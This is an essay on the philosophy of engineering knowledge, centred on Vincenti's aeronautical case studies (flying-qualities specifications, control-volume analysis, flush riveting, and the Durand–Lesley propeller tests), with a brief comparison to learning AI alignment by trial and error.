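# How engineers learn to design, and whether AI alignment can be learned the same way

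## Is engineering knowledge just applied science?

Engineering knowledge is what engineers need to know to design, make and run things that work. Some of it is plainly science, such as the strength of steel or the way air flows over a surface. Some of it looks less like science, such as how thick to make a plate, which test to trust, or when a drawing is good enough to send to the workshop. Analytic philosophers took up the subject only in the 1960s, beginning with a dispute over whether engineers have their own body of knowledge or simply apply what scientists have discovered. The answer affects how we should expect people to learn to build a kind of thing that nobody has built before.

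### What a designer decides

Engineering work consists of design, production and operation, which includes repair. *What Engineers Know*, by the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2001), starts from G.F.C. Rogers's definition of engineering as the organised work of designing and constructing things that change the physical world to meet a recognised need. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian whose studies have shaped most later discussion, added operation to that definition and then concentrated on design.

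An aircraft project usually starts with a loosely defined demand from an airline or an air force. The designers turn it into a technical problem and lay out the airplane's general arrangement and proportions. They then divide the work into parts such as the wing, fuselage and landing gear, and keep dividing it down to details such as the wing's cross-section. In Vincenti's description, which Pitt quotes at length, the designers move back and forth between these levels many times. They sketch a candidate, check it by calculation or test, find that it won't do the job, and change it. If the wing comes out too heavy, they may have to reconsider the layout of the whole airplane. They also have to make trade-offs with incomplete knowledge.

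Comparing designs on several criteria may not produce an overall winner. For example, three wings might rank A, B, C from best to worst on weight, B, C, A on cost, and C, A, B on ease of manufacture. Two of the three criteria then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's result also applies to design criteria, so in most such problems "the optimal design" has no rigorous meaning. Designers can avoid the problem if they and the client agree on a common scale, such as how much money each kilogram saved is worth, but no physical theory supplies that scale.

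### The applied-science view

The applied-science view is that engineering consists of applying knowledge that science has already produced. Its crude form was the motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". According to *Engineering in an Increasingly Complex Society*, the motto was at least a generation out of date by then, because engineers in the chemical and electrical industries had long been running their own research programmes. Nevertheless, the applied-science view dominated science and technology policy for decades after the Second World War, according to *A Neglected Topic*.

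In *Technology as Applied Science*, the Argentine physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge (1966) gave a much stronger version of the view, arguing against people who saw technologies as crafts without theory. He granted that technology is about action while science is about what is the case, but held that modern technologists act on theories of two types. Substantive theories, such as the aerodynamics of a wing, concern the thing acted upon and are largely applications of scientific theories. Operative theories concern the action itself, such as how to schedule a fleet of aircraft. These do not come from science, but Bunge thought that technologists build and test them by the method of science, using idealised models, abstract concepts and predictions that they check against data.

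Bunge also doubted that success in action validates a rule, and this part of his case is hard to dismiss. A rule can work for reasons that its users misunderstand. A builder who knows only that beams of a certain depth have held so far cannot tell whether the same proportions will work at twice the span. Knowing how the stress in a beam grows with its length and its own weight would let the builder work it out. On this view, practice may well produce a good rule, but engineers need the underlying law to know where the rule stops holding.

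### The case the historians made

The American historian Edwin Layton used historical evidence to argue against the view that engineering knowledge is just applied science. In "Mirror-Image Twins" (1971), he compared the communities of science and technology in nineteenth-century America. Engineers had modeled their colleges, societies and journals on those of the scientists, but the two groups had opposite values. Scientists gave the highest standing to general theory, while engineers gave it to people who designed or built things that worked, and thought less of pure theorists. In "Technology as Knowledge" (1974), Layton argued that technology has its own body of thought and that its branches have design in common. According to *Empirical Studies*, he quoted the philosopher Alexandre Koyré, who had held that scientific knowledge must be transformed before engineers can use it.

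The historian Eugene Ferguson (1977), in *The Mind's Eye*, also called it "modern folklore" to assume that whatever knowledge an artefact embodies must derive from science. He wrote that craftsmen, inventors and engineers had decided the shape and dimensions of most everyday objects, and had done much of that thinking in pictures. Steam engines were in use before thermodynamics existed, and Pitt, following Vincenti, gives the Egyptian pyramids and Roman roads as further examples of engineering that came before the relevant science.

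Ancient examples do not refute Bunge, though, because his claim excluded crafts and was about modern technology, which engineers plainly do build using scientific theories. To answer him, the historians needed cases from industries that relied heavily on science, and Vincenti supplied the best of them.

### Walter Vincenti

Vincenti (1917–2019) trained at Stanford and in 1940 became the fourth engineer at the Ames Aeronautical Laboratory in California, part of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA. He ran one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States there, then returned to Stanford as a professor in 1957. He turned to history around 1970, prompted partly by a lunchtime question from the economist Nathan Rosenberg, "What is it you engineers really do?", which he retells in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). The book presents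 case studies from aeronautics in the first half of the twentieth century, then tries to classify what designers know and where they get it. Vincenti rejects the applied-science view on the opening pages. As a smaller piece of evidence, he notes that Stanford's engineering school needed its own library because engineers use documents that the physics and chemistry libraries do not keep. His material comes from a single field, and his account of the design process deals with normal design, in which engineers improve a familiar kind of device.

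In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti described a case he had studied with Rosenberg. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson had to carry a railway over the Menai Strait in Wales. Engineers thought a suspension bridge too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of Royal Navy ships. Stephenson proposed running the trains through two iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. Tests showed that the thin plates on the upper side tended to buckle under compression, a problem nobody had studied. Stephenson and his colleagues had no theory to start from, so they worked out by experiment how to prevent it. Few engineers copied the bridge, which used too much iron and had poor ventilation, but builders of cranes and ships used the results of the tests.

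The bridge dates from before the relevant theory existed. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) revisits a case where theory was available, his own wind-tunnel work of 1946 to 1948. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had just calculated the drag of triangular wings at supersonic speed, using a simplified theory that treats air as frictionless. Each wing had a ridge where it was thickest. According to Puckett's calculations, moving the ridge far enough forward would reduce the drag to a low minimum.

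Vincenti's group built one wing with the ridge a fifth of the way back from the leading edge and another with the ridge halfway back. The forward ridge should have given less drag, but it gave more. The engineers suspected friction, which depends on whether the thin layer of air next to the surface flows smoothly or becomes turbulent. They spent about a month adapting a British technique to test this. They coated the wings with a liquid, mainly glycerin, that evaporates faster under turbulent air, ran the tunnel, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the wing with the ridge halfway back and about one quarter of the other. Moving the ridge forward had reduced pressure drag, as Puckett calculated, but it had also made more of the flow turbulent, which increased friction.

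Puckett's theory remained sound for a frictionless gas, and the engineers used his pressure calculations to explain why the turbulence spread. They learned how far a designer could rely on the theory when choosing the shape of a real wing. Physicists have little reason to ask that question, and deduction from Puckett's equations could not have answered it, because the equations leave out friction.

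In *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, de Vries tested the historians' position outside aeronautics, on the manufacture of computer chips. In the 1960s Else Kooi, a chemist at the Philips laboratory in the Netherlands, heated a slice of silicon coated with silicon nitride, hoping that oxide would grow under the coating. It grew only on the bare back of the slice. Kooi saw at once that a patterned coating would let him choose where oxide grew, and that the result would be flat and well insulated, as chip-makers wanted. Years of troubleshooting followed. When cracks appeared in the corners of the structures, he guessed that a thin extra layer of oxide would relieve the strain, and it did. The case also partly supports Bunge, because Kooi drew throughout on published papers on oxide chemistry and on his own doctoral research. De Vries relied mainly on Kooi's memoir and an interview, so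 the account comes almost wholly from the inventor's side.

### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can say

Much of what these engineers had learned was how to do something. Vincenti described it using a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. An engineer may know that smooth flow causes less friction than turbulent flow and still not know how to shape a wing so that the flow stays smooth. Ryle denied that skill consists in consulting facts before acting. Consulting facts can itself be done well or badly, so if every skill required consulting facts first, each consultation would require another before it, without end.

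Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for skill and judgement that people cannot fully put into words. A mechanic riveting the aluminium skin of an aircraft learns by feel how much pressure to apply, and could describe it to a newcomer only roughly. Designers have this kind of knowledge too. A 2014 article in STRUCTURE magazine lists, among the things structural engineers know, practical information that they pick up mostly on the job and often hold unconsciously.

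Know-how and tacit knowledge overlap, but they aren't the same. A written procedure for sizing a bolt is know-how, but it isn't tacit, because anyone can read it. According to *Methods as a Form of Engineering Knowledge*, design methods of this sort are a distinct type of engineering knowledge, and Vincenti's classification has no proper place for them. The difference matters in practice because a firm can send another firm a written procedure, but has to send people to pass on tacit knowledge.

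### How far the difference goes

This work led to what can be called the practice view, that designers learn much of what they know by building, testing, operating and failing, and only part of it from science. Nobody in the debate thinks that engineers could do without science. Vincenti quotes a British engineer who told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1922 that aeroplanes are designed "by art", but immediately added that engineering has scientific foundations. Vincenti himself distinguished scientists from engineers by their goals. Scientists do research to gain knowledge, while engineers do it to help design, manufacture or operate things, even when an onlooker in the laboratory could not tell the two apart.

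Pitt goes further and thinks engineering knowledge is more secure than scientific knowledge. He argues that scientific claims depend on theories and fall when those theories fall, whereas an engineer's handbook of measured stresses remains good whatever happens to the theories, and anyone can use it anywhere if they allow for the circumstances. Allowing for the circumstances is most of the difficulty. Stephenson could not have looked up the buckling of his tubes, because no one had yet built anything like them, and a reader cannot tell from a handbook when new circumstances have made it useless. Superseded theories also often stay reliable within their range, and engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics. Pitt is therefore comparing engineering's successes with science's failures, and his comparison does not answer Bunge's question about the limits of a working rule.

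According to de Vries, most philosophers of technology now accept that technological knowledge differs from scientific knowledge, though they have said much less about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats Bunge's position and his opponents' as compatible, since engineers can pursue a different end from scientists while using much the same means. That seems right as far as the definitions go, but anyone trying to build something new faces the narrower question of how much they can work out beforehand and how much they can learn only by trial.

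The same issue arises for language models, computer programs that take in text and produce more text, a small piece at a time. Developers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour as rules. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in a very large network, over an immense quantity of text, until the program predicts well what comes next. Further training pushes the numbers towards the kind of answer the developers want. Alignment is making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Developers have learned much of what they know about alignment by training a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, which is roughly how Vincenti's group learned about wings. It is still unclear whether they can learn to align far more capable systems this way, or whether experience with present models leaves them like a builder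 whose beams have always held and who now has to span twice the distance.

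## What do engineers know that science does not supply?

In chapter 7 of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Vincenti drew on his case studies to sort what designers know into six categories and to list seven activities through which engineers acquire that knowledge.

Fundamental design concepts are ideas about how a kind of device works and what shape it usually takes. Criteria and specifications turn what a client wants into numerical values that an engineer can measure. Theoretical tools range from pure mathematics to formulas that hold for only one kind of device, and *Methods as a Form of Engineering Knowledge* also includes assumptions that engineers know to be false but find useful. Quantitative data include both measured properties and recommended values. Practical considerations come from experience of how people make, use and maintain things. Design instrumentalities are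 knowledge of how to design, such as step-by-step procedures, ways of picturing a mechanism, and judgement.

Engineers take some knowledge from science. They also learn by inventing, by doing their own theoretical and experimental research, by designing, by working out how to produce their designs, and by direct trial, which means trying the actual device in the conditions of its use. The table gives an example for each category, with the activity that contributed most to it.

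| Category | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | An airplane gets its lift from fixed wings and its thrust from a separate engine | Invention |
| Criteria and specifications | The lowest rate of roll that pilots find acceptable, for a given wingspan and speed | Direct trial |
| Theoretical tools | Control-volume analysis, which finds forces from what flows in and out of a region | Transfer from science, then theoretical engineering research |
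| Quantitative data | Measurements of propeller performance that two Stanford engineers made from 1916 to 1926 | Experimental engineering research |
| Practical considerations | Which ways of fitting a smooth rivet suit a thin sheet of metal | Production |
| Design instrumentalities | Knowing when to stop refining a part and reconsider the whole layout | Design practice |

The third column is a simplification, because in Vincenti's scheme one activity can contribute to several categories, and he offered his own chart for discussion rather than as a strict division. Only one of the seven activities brings in knowledge from science, but the count is a poor measure of importance, because a single transfer, such as Newton's laws of motion, can support almost everything else a designer does. The case studies are better evidence because they show what engineers still needed to know after applying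 the science.

### How pilots' opinions became numbers

In 1910 aircraft builders disagreed about whether an airplane should be stable. A stable airplane returns to steady flight after a gust, even if the pilot has let go of the stick. Vincenti tells the story in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, an article for Invention & Technology. He points out that a ship must be stable or it will capsize, but a child can easily ride an unstable bicycle. The more stable a vehicle is, the harder it is to change its course. European experimenters, who had worked mostly with unpiloted models, wanted a kind of winged car that needed only steering. The Wright brothers cared more about control, and their 1903 airplane was unstable.

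In 1911 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan published the first rigorous analysis of how an airplane responds to a disturbance, and researchers in Britain and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were soon measuring stability in wind tunnels. Their measurements showed how stable a design was, but not how stable it should be. Pilots flew unstable airplanes such as the Sopwith Camel and the Curtiss Jenny, on which thousands of Americans learned to fly. In 1921 the engineer Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen, both at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), reported after two years of flight tests that pilots generally could not tell a stable machine from an unstable one if the controls were light.

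Opinion shifted over the next fifteen years because the pilot's job changed. Flights became longer and more tiring, landings became faster, and pilots had to fly on instruments and take their hands off the controls to work the radio. By 1935 nearly everyone agreed that an airplane should be somewhat stable, but not too stable. Designers still needed to know how much was enough, and what else made an airplane pleasant and safe to fly. Vincenti divides the work that answered them, from 1918 to 1943, into seven steps:

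1. Engineers and pilots became familiar with the airplane and recognised the problem. Norton and Allen's flights were part of this.
2. Engineers identified the basic variables and worked out concepts and criteria. Two variables that mattered a great deal were the force a pilot has to apply to the controls and the distance the controls move.
3. They developed instruments and flying techniques to measure these things in the air. In *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, H. A. Soulé (1940) describes fitting hydraulic cylinders to a control wheel, and borrowing a brake-pedal gauge that the Bendix company had made for cars.
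4. Pilots refined their opinions about which qualities they wanted.
5. Researchers combined the variables, the instruments and the opinions into a planned programme. It began with the specification for the DC-4 airliner, for which Edward Warner had consulted airline pilots, engineers and researchers.
6. They measured many kinds of airplane. Soulé's group tried out its methods on a five-seat Stinson in 1937, and by 1941 the NACA had completed tests on 16 airplanes.
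7. They compared the measurements with what pilots thought and wrote general specifications.

The steps overlapped and affected one another. Soulé noted that the NACA was choosing its variables, developing its instruments and collecting its data at the same time.

The NACA engineer Robert Gilruth set out the results in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, a report dated 1943. One of the requirements concerns how fast an airplane can roll when the pilot moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wing tips:

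pb / 2V ≥ 0.07

Here p is the maximum rate of roll in radians per second, b is the wingspan in feet and V is the true airspeed in feet per second. As the airplane rolls, each wing tip moves up or down at a speed of pb/2 while it travels forward at V, so it follows a corkscrew path. The ratio of these two speeds gives the angle of that path. A fighter with a 40-foot span flying at 300 feet per second must therefore be able to roll at 1.05 radians, or about 60 degrees, per second. An airliner with a 100-foot span at the same speed needs only about 24 degrees per second. The pilot must be able to do this with no more than 30 pounds of force on the stick, at any speed up to 80 per cent of the airplane's maximum in level flight.

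Gilruth got the figure of 0.07 by comparing pilots' opinions with measurements on some 20 airplanes of different sizes. Pilots always considered airplanes below that value unsatisfactory. Aerodynamic theory can explain why the ratio is worth measuring and help a designer predict it from a drawing, but it cannot supply the 0.07, because that depends on what pilots need.

Other requirements combined the pilot's needs with the strength of the airplane. Pilots found a fighter heavy to fly if they had to pull with more than 6 pounds for each g of acceleration in a turn. But with a very light stick, a pilot could overload the wings by accident, so Gilruth required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the structure's load limit. For a fighter with a limit of 9 g, that is about 4 pounds per g, so the designer had to aim for between 4 and 6.

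The engineers also learned that one motion they had worried about did not matter. After a disturbance, an airplane may slowly rise and fall while its speed varies, and mathematicians had a good theory of this motion. Soulé's tentative requirements said that each cycle should last at least 40 seconds and that the motion should shrink to a fifth within four cycles, though he warned that the numbers were unreliable for lack of data. The Stinson's cycles were too short at every speed up to 140 miles per hour. Flight tests showed no connection between this motion and how well pilots could fly the airplane, and Gilruth left the requirement out. In a passage reproduced in *eng qua eng*, an online collection of engineers' writings, Vincenti says that concern with the long oscillation had blinded the aeronautical community for 25 years, and he calls this a warning about using mathematical theory uncritically.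 The theory described the motion correctly, but the engineers had wrongly assumed that pilots would mind it.

Knowledge of this kind depends on the pilots and airplanes from which engineers got it. Harper and Cooper note in their 1984 lecture, *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, that the Wrights themselves changed how their machines handled once they could make longer flights. The agreement on stability lasted for decades, until automatic controls let designers build deliberately unstable fighters, which respond faster. A computer continually moves the control surfaces so that the airplane still feels stable to the pilot.

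### A tool that physics textbooks lacked

Physicists usually apply Newton's laws to a definite body of matter, such as a falling ball. For a fluid, that body is a "material volume", which moves with the particles inside it. Sonin (2003) begins his MIT course notes with this approach. Designers of turbines and jet engines find it awkward, because new water or air is always flowing through the machine. In control-volume analysis, they draw an imaginary boundary around the machine, usually keep it still, and add up the mass, momentum and energy that cross it.

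Daniel Bernoulli used the idea in 1738 to find the force of a jet of water on a flat plate. Suppose the jet has a cross-section of 0.001 square metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. Then 0.02 cubic metres of water, or 20 kilograms, cross the boundary every second, carrying 20 × 20 = 400 units of forward momentum. The plate turns the water sideways, so the water leaves with no forward momentum. Force is the rate at which momentum changes, so the jet pushes on the plate with 400 newtons. A designer choosing bolts to hold the plate needs this total force, and can calculate it without knowing the pressure at any point on the plate or the path of any drop of water. A physicist studying the flow might want those details.

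Engineers were slow to turn control volumes into a general method. According to *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem*, which follows Vincenti's history, they used control volumes only occasionally before about 1910, and mostly without saying so. Leonhard Euler analysed a turbine this way in 1754, and Robert Froude a ship's propeller in 1889. Textbooks repeated such solutions but did not discuss the technique systematically. Physics textbooks left it out, so engineers had to develop it themselves, and Vincenti traces that work from 1912 to 1953.

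He wrote, as quoted by LibreTexts, that the method provides "an explicit method of bookkeeping" for the flows. He thought that organising its teaching around physical laws instead of particular devices helped engineers recognise the same kind of problem in an unfamiliar machine, which matters when they are designing something new.

The method contains no physics beyond Newton's laws and the conservation of mass and energy. Bunge could fairly call it a substantive theory derived from science, and of the three cases it is the most favourable to the applied-science view. The engineers contributed a form of these laws that designers could use when they could not calculate what happened inside the machine.

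### What riveters knew

In the early 1930s, builders of metal airplanes commonly fastened the skin with rivets whose rounded heads stuck out into the air. Builders switched to flush rivets because aluminium airplanes were getting faster, which made the drag of the heads worth removing, according to *Invention of Flush Riveting*, an aviation forum post in which the amateur builder terrye summarises Vincenti's chapter.

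A flush rivet has a cone-shaped head that sits in a matching hollow, level with the sheet's surface. Workers make the hollow by cutting it out of the sheet (countersinking) or by pressing the sheet into a cone-shaped dent (dimpling). Countersinking works badly in a thin sheet because it leaves too little metal around the rivet. Dimpling suits thin sheets, but the sheet or frame underneath needs a hollow to match, and the metal may crack if the bend is too sharp.

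A designer could no longer choose the thickness of the skin for strength and weight alone, because it also determined how the workshop had to make many thousands of joints. If the workshop could not make a joint reliably, the designer had to change the drawing. Vincenti uses the case to show that production can influence design, with engineers going back and forth between the two until both work. It is the only case in his book that is not mainly about design.

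To drive a rivet by hand, one worker typically holds a powered hammer against its head while another presses a steel bar against the far end, which the blows flatten. Too little hammering leaves the joint loose, and too much distorts the skin, which the flush rivet was meant to keep smooth. Engineers could measure the rivet's strength, which Vincenti calls descriptive knowledge, and specify the size of the hole, which he calls prescriptive knowledge. The mechanics' feel for how hard to press was tacit knowledge.

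Some tacit knowledge stays tacit only until somebody finds a way to measure it. Pilots once relied on the feel of the stick alone, until the NACA turned much of that feel into pounds of stick force per g. A machine that squeezes each rivet with a preset force can likewise replace the mechanic's touch on joints it can reach. The riveting case therefore shows that skilled people often know when something is right before engineers know what to measure, but not that any engineering knowledge is impossible to write down. Gilruth could arrive at 0.07 only because pilots already had opinions about which airplanes rolled well.

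### Are methods a seventh category?

Martin Stacey and five co-authors object that Vincenti's scheme has no proper place for methods. In *Methods as a Form of Engineering Knowledge*, they define the core of a method as an explicit statement of the steps to follow to get a result. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, engineers list the ways a product or process could fail, then judge how likely and severe each failure is and how they would detect it. Engineering schools spend much of their time teaching methods, and aerospace regulators require particular ones for safety-critical systems.

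Stacey and his co-authors look for methods in three of Vincenti's categories of engineering knowledge. The first is theoretical tools, but a tool such as an equation for stress is different from guidance on when and in what order to use it. The second, practical considerations, includes rules of thumb, but these describe what the product should be like, whereas a method describes how engineers should work. In the third, design instrumentalities, they find only very general problem-solving strategies, and nothing like the specific procedures that engineers learn.

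Vincenti's defenders could object that failure analysis belongs among his design instrumentalities, which include structured procedures, and that he merely gave too few examples. He said that he had added the category for balance and had not tried to cover it fully. His own flying-qualities case also contains a clear example of a method. To measure the slow oscillation, Soulé's pilots set the airplane at a steady speed, pushed the stick forward until it was flying 5 to 10 miles per hour faster, let go, and recorded how the speed changed. Vincenti treats the development of such techniques as one of his seven steps. He knew about methods, so the criticism is more convincing as a claim that he neglected them than as a claim that they need their own category.

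The new category would also do little to separate engineering from science. The paper accepts that a procedure for sequencing DNA or running a psychology experiment is the same sort of knowledge. The category does highlight that engineers can apply a method more widely than the evidence for it justifies. Six Sigma began as a way of controlling variation in manufacturing, and companies later extended it to product development. One of the paper's authors watched a firm measure the distances between desks to find out who might be talking to whom. The firm said it had learned something useful, but success in the factory was no evidence that the method would work in an office. Showing that a method amounts to knowledge at all would require finding that teams using it do better than equally experienced teams without it, on the kind of problem they mean to use it for.

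### Ferguson's complaint about engineering schools

Ferguson argued in 1977 that engineers do much of their thinking in pictures, and later claimed that engineering schools had stopped teaching them to do it. In *How Engineers Lose Touch*, an article for Invention & Technology, he says that until the 1960s American students drew constantly, worked in foundries and metal shops, and visited power plants and steel mills. Schools then cut drawing and shop work, partly because government money for scientific research moved professors towards analysis. By the 1980s students were relying on computer programs whose assumptions they could not see. Ferguson thought this was dangerous because nearly all engineering failures come from faulty judgement rather than faulty calculation.

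One of his examples is a refrigerator compressor that General Electric introduced in 1986. The designers chose a rotary type common in air conditioners, where a stream of air cools it, but refrigerators have no such airstream. The company cut short the lifetime tests. A technician with thirty years in the laboratory had noticed discoloured metal and worn bearings, and said that the compressors had not failed but "didn't look right, either". Managers discounted his opinion, and General Electric later replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million.

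A study of structural engineers at work, which *eng qua eng* reproduces in part, supports Ferguson's view of what engineers need. Once the engineers had chosen their assumptions, the mathematics was usually easy. Choosing them was the hard part and took what they called engineering judgement, which they valued highly and found difficult to describe. One engineer worked out his answers by approximate methods and then set up the computer model to match them, because reviewers and city officials trusted computers.

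Ferguson's case against the schools is weaker. The compressor project had a technician with the practical knowledge he prized, and it failed because managers facing a deadline ignored that technician. Ferguson also took his examples from newspaper reports of failures, without counting successes, and he did not compare engineers trained before the 1960s with those trained later. Engineers of the older kind also had disasters, including one he describes, the collapse of a bridge near Quebec during construction in 1907, which killed 74 workmen. He also doubted that repairs to the Hubble Space Telescope could keep up with its faults, but astronauts corrected its optics in 1993 and it went on working for decades.

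If failures had become rarer in comparable projects as schools dropped drawing and shop work, that would count against him, although better materials and stricter regulation could also explain the change. Judgement is also hard to check. The study of structural engineers found that they could seldom test a judgement except by waiting to see whether the building stood, and that they might be unable to trace a failure to a particular decision.

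## How do engineers proceed when no theory is adequate?

Designers often have to choose a shape before anyone can calculate how well it will work, as propeller designers did during the First World War. A propeller blade acts as a twisted wing that turns as it moves forward, so each part meets the air at a different speed and angle. Engineers had a theory that divided the blade into short strips and treated each strip as a piece of an ordinary wing. But they had to correct the wing data for the blade's proportions and speed and for interference between blades, among other things. According to *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, the state of these corrections was "far from satisfactory".

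Engineers who lack an adequate theory of a device can use parameter variation, which means measuring the device's performance while changing its features or operating conditions one by one. The English engineer John Smeaton tested model water wheels this way in the 1750s. Vincenti's main example is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926.

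### Forty-eight wooden propellers

Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes the first series, which used 48 two-bladed models, each 3 feet across. He and Lesley wanted design data that covered the field with some regularity, so they chose five features and gave each of them two or three values:

- The pitch was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter. Pitch is the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood.
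- The pitch was either uniform along the blade or varied from hub to tip.
- The average width of the blade was 15 or 20 per cent of the propeller's radius.
- The outline of the blade was nearly straight-sided, or curved and tapering.
- The face that pushes on the air was flat or cambered, meaning slightly hollow.

They built all 48 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) of three values of the first feature and two values of each of the other four. For any one feature, they could then compare propellers that differed only in that feature.

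They carved the models by hand from sugar pine, checking the shape against templates. In each run they kept the wind tunnel fan at a steady speed and turned the model at a series of rates. For each observation they needed the wind speed, air density, rotation rate, thrust and torque, which is the twisting effort needed to keep the propeller turning. They weighed the thrust on a balance. For the torque, they drove the propeller through a coiled spring with an electrical contact on each side of it. If both contacts passed their brushes at the same instant, a telephone receiver clicked. When the propeller was under load, the spring twisted and the clicks stopped. The experimenter moved one brush until the clicks came back, and the distance he moved it gave the torque.

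Some of the results would have been hard to guess. Varying the pitch to give every part of the blade the same angle to the oncoming air generally made the models slightly less efficient than those with uniform pitch, though Durand pointed out that a different angle might have done better. Cambered faces let a propeller absorb between 11 and 35 per cent more engine power, but flat faces were clearly more efficient. Higher pitch gave higher efficiency in the usual working range. Lower pitch was better when the airplane was moving slowly and the propeller was turning fast, so a designer had to compromise between cruising and take-off.

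### Why a small propeller can stand in for a large one

Wind-tunnel models, calculations and simulations are vicarious trials, meaning substitutes for direct trial. The propeller models were useful only if a designer could convert their results to full size, and four quantities make this possible. None has units, so their values are the same whether an engineer measures in feet or metres.

The first is the advance ratio:

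J = V / (nD)

Here V is the airplane's speed through the air in metres per second, n is the number of turns the propeller makes per second, and D is the propeller's diameter in metres. V/n is the distance the airplane moves during one turn, so J is that distance measured in propeller diameters. J also determines the angle of the corkscrew path that each part of the blade follows, much as Gilruth's pb/2V does for the tip of a wing. If a model and a full-size propeller have the same shape and the same J, the air meets matching parts of their blades at the same angle.

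The thrust coefficient and the power coefficient are:

C_T = T / (ρn²D⁴)

C_P = P / (ρn³D⁵)

T is the thrust in newtons, P is the power in watts that the propeller takes from its shaft, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the density of the air in kilograms per cubic metre. The efficiency η (eta) is the share of the shaft's power that goes into moving the airplane forward. The useful power is thrust times speed, so η = TV/P. Replacing T and P by their coefficients cancels the density and most of the n's and D's, which leaves:

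η = J · C_T / C_P

Take an airplane that flies at 50 metres per second with a propeller 2.5 metres across making 25 turns per second. The airplane moves 2 metres in each turn, so J = 50 / (25 × 2.5) = 0.8. Suppose tests on a model of the same shape gave C_T = 0.06 and C_P = 0.06 at this value of J. The efficiency is then 0.8 × 0.06 / 0.06 = 0.8, so a fifth of the engine's power is lost. In air at sea-level density, 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, the coefficients give a thrust of about 1,790 newtons and a shaft power of about 112 kilowatts.

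An engineer could get those coefficients from a 3-foot model in a wind of 20 metres per second. The model would have to turn about 27 times per second to reach the same J, and would produce about 38 newtons of thrust. The full-size propeller has 2.5 times the airspeed and about 2.7 times the diameter. Thrust grows with the square of each, so it produces about 47 times as much.

The calculation assumes that only J matters. To examine this assumption, Durand listed fifteen things that might affect a propeller, including the finish of its surface and the turbulence of the air. By giving the model the same shape and finish as the full-size propeller, and assuming similar turbulence, he reduced the list to eight. These were the diameter, the forward speed, the rate of rotation, the stiffness and density of the blade material, and the density, viscosity (internal friction) and speed of sound of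 the air.

Eight quantities that involve only mass, length and time combine into five independent ratios. If all five are the same for the model and the full-size propeller, so are the coefficients. However, no small model can match all five in ordinary air. A model a third of the size, for example, needs three times the full-size propeller's wind speed to match the ratio that contains viscosity, but the same wind speed to match the ratio that contains the speed of sound.

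Durand therefore had to decide what to ignore. He left out viscosity because he thought the air around a propeller was too turbulent for it to matter much. He also left out the compression of air at high speed and the bending of the blades, because the available experiments suggested that their effects were usually small. That left only J. He said abstract reasoning could not justify the rule and that its authority had to come from experience, which meant testing full-size propellers in flight.

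### From the charts to the air

Durand plotted the coefficients and the efficiency of each model against J. (He divided the thrust by V² where engineers now divide by n²D², so multiplying his thrust coefficient by J² gives the modern one.) In a sample problem, he considered an 8-foot propeller of a shape he had tested, turning 1,200 times a minute on an airplane flying at 72 miles per hour at 3,000 feet. J is 0.66 in this case, and from the curves and the density of the air at that height, he found a thrust of 347 pounds, a shaft power of 89.5 horsepower and an efficiency of 74 per cent.

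More often, designers knew the engine's power and speed of rotation, the airplane's speed and the altitude, and wanted to know how large the propeller should be. Durand drew a second set of charts on logarithmic scales, so that a designer could multiply and divide by laying off lengths with a ruler. He gave instructions for ten kinds of problem, depending on which quantities the designer already knew. The charts didn't cover an airplane standing still at the start of take-off, when J is zero. In 1918 Lesley measured the standing thrust and power of 67 models.

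In 1924 Lesley flew five full-size propellers on a Vought VE-7 airplane, while Durand tested models of them at Stanford. Lesley's group did not measure the thrust directly but calculated it, as Durand and Lesley (1926) explain in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*. They first glided the airplane with the propeller turning at a rate that gave almost no thrust. In a steady glide the drag equals the part of the weight that acts along the flight path, so they calculated the drag from the weight and the angle of descent. They then flew under power at 50 to 135 miles per hour. The thrust had to equal the drag at that speed, plus part of the weight if the airplane was climbing. They got the power from a calibration of the engine on the ground.

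The efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher. An error that raises both by the same percentage doesn't change the efficiency, because efficiency depends on their ratio. But it matters to the designer, because a propeller that absorbs more power than the charts predict holds the engine below its intended speed.

The flight tests had errors of their own. The measured angle of the flight path could be off by half a degree, which changes the calculated thrust by nearly 1 per cent of the airplane's weight. Thrust is only a fraction of the weight, so this error could explain much of the gap in a single reading, though less in an average of many. The engine also lost about 3.5 per cent of its power during the programme, and the researchers had to estimate how much it had lost by each flight. They could say with some confidence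 that the models were a good guide to efficiency, but they could not attribute the whole gap to the models.

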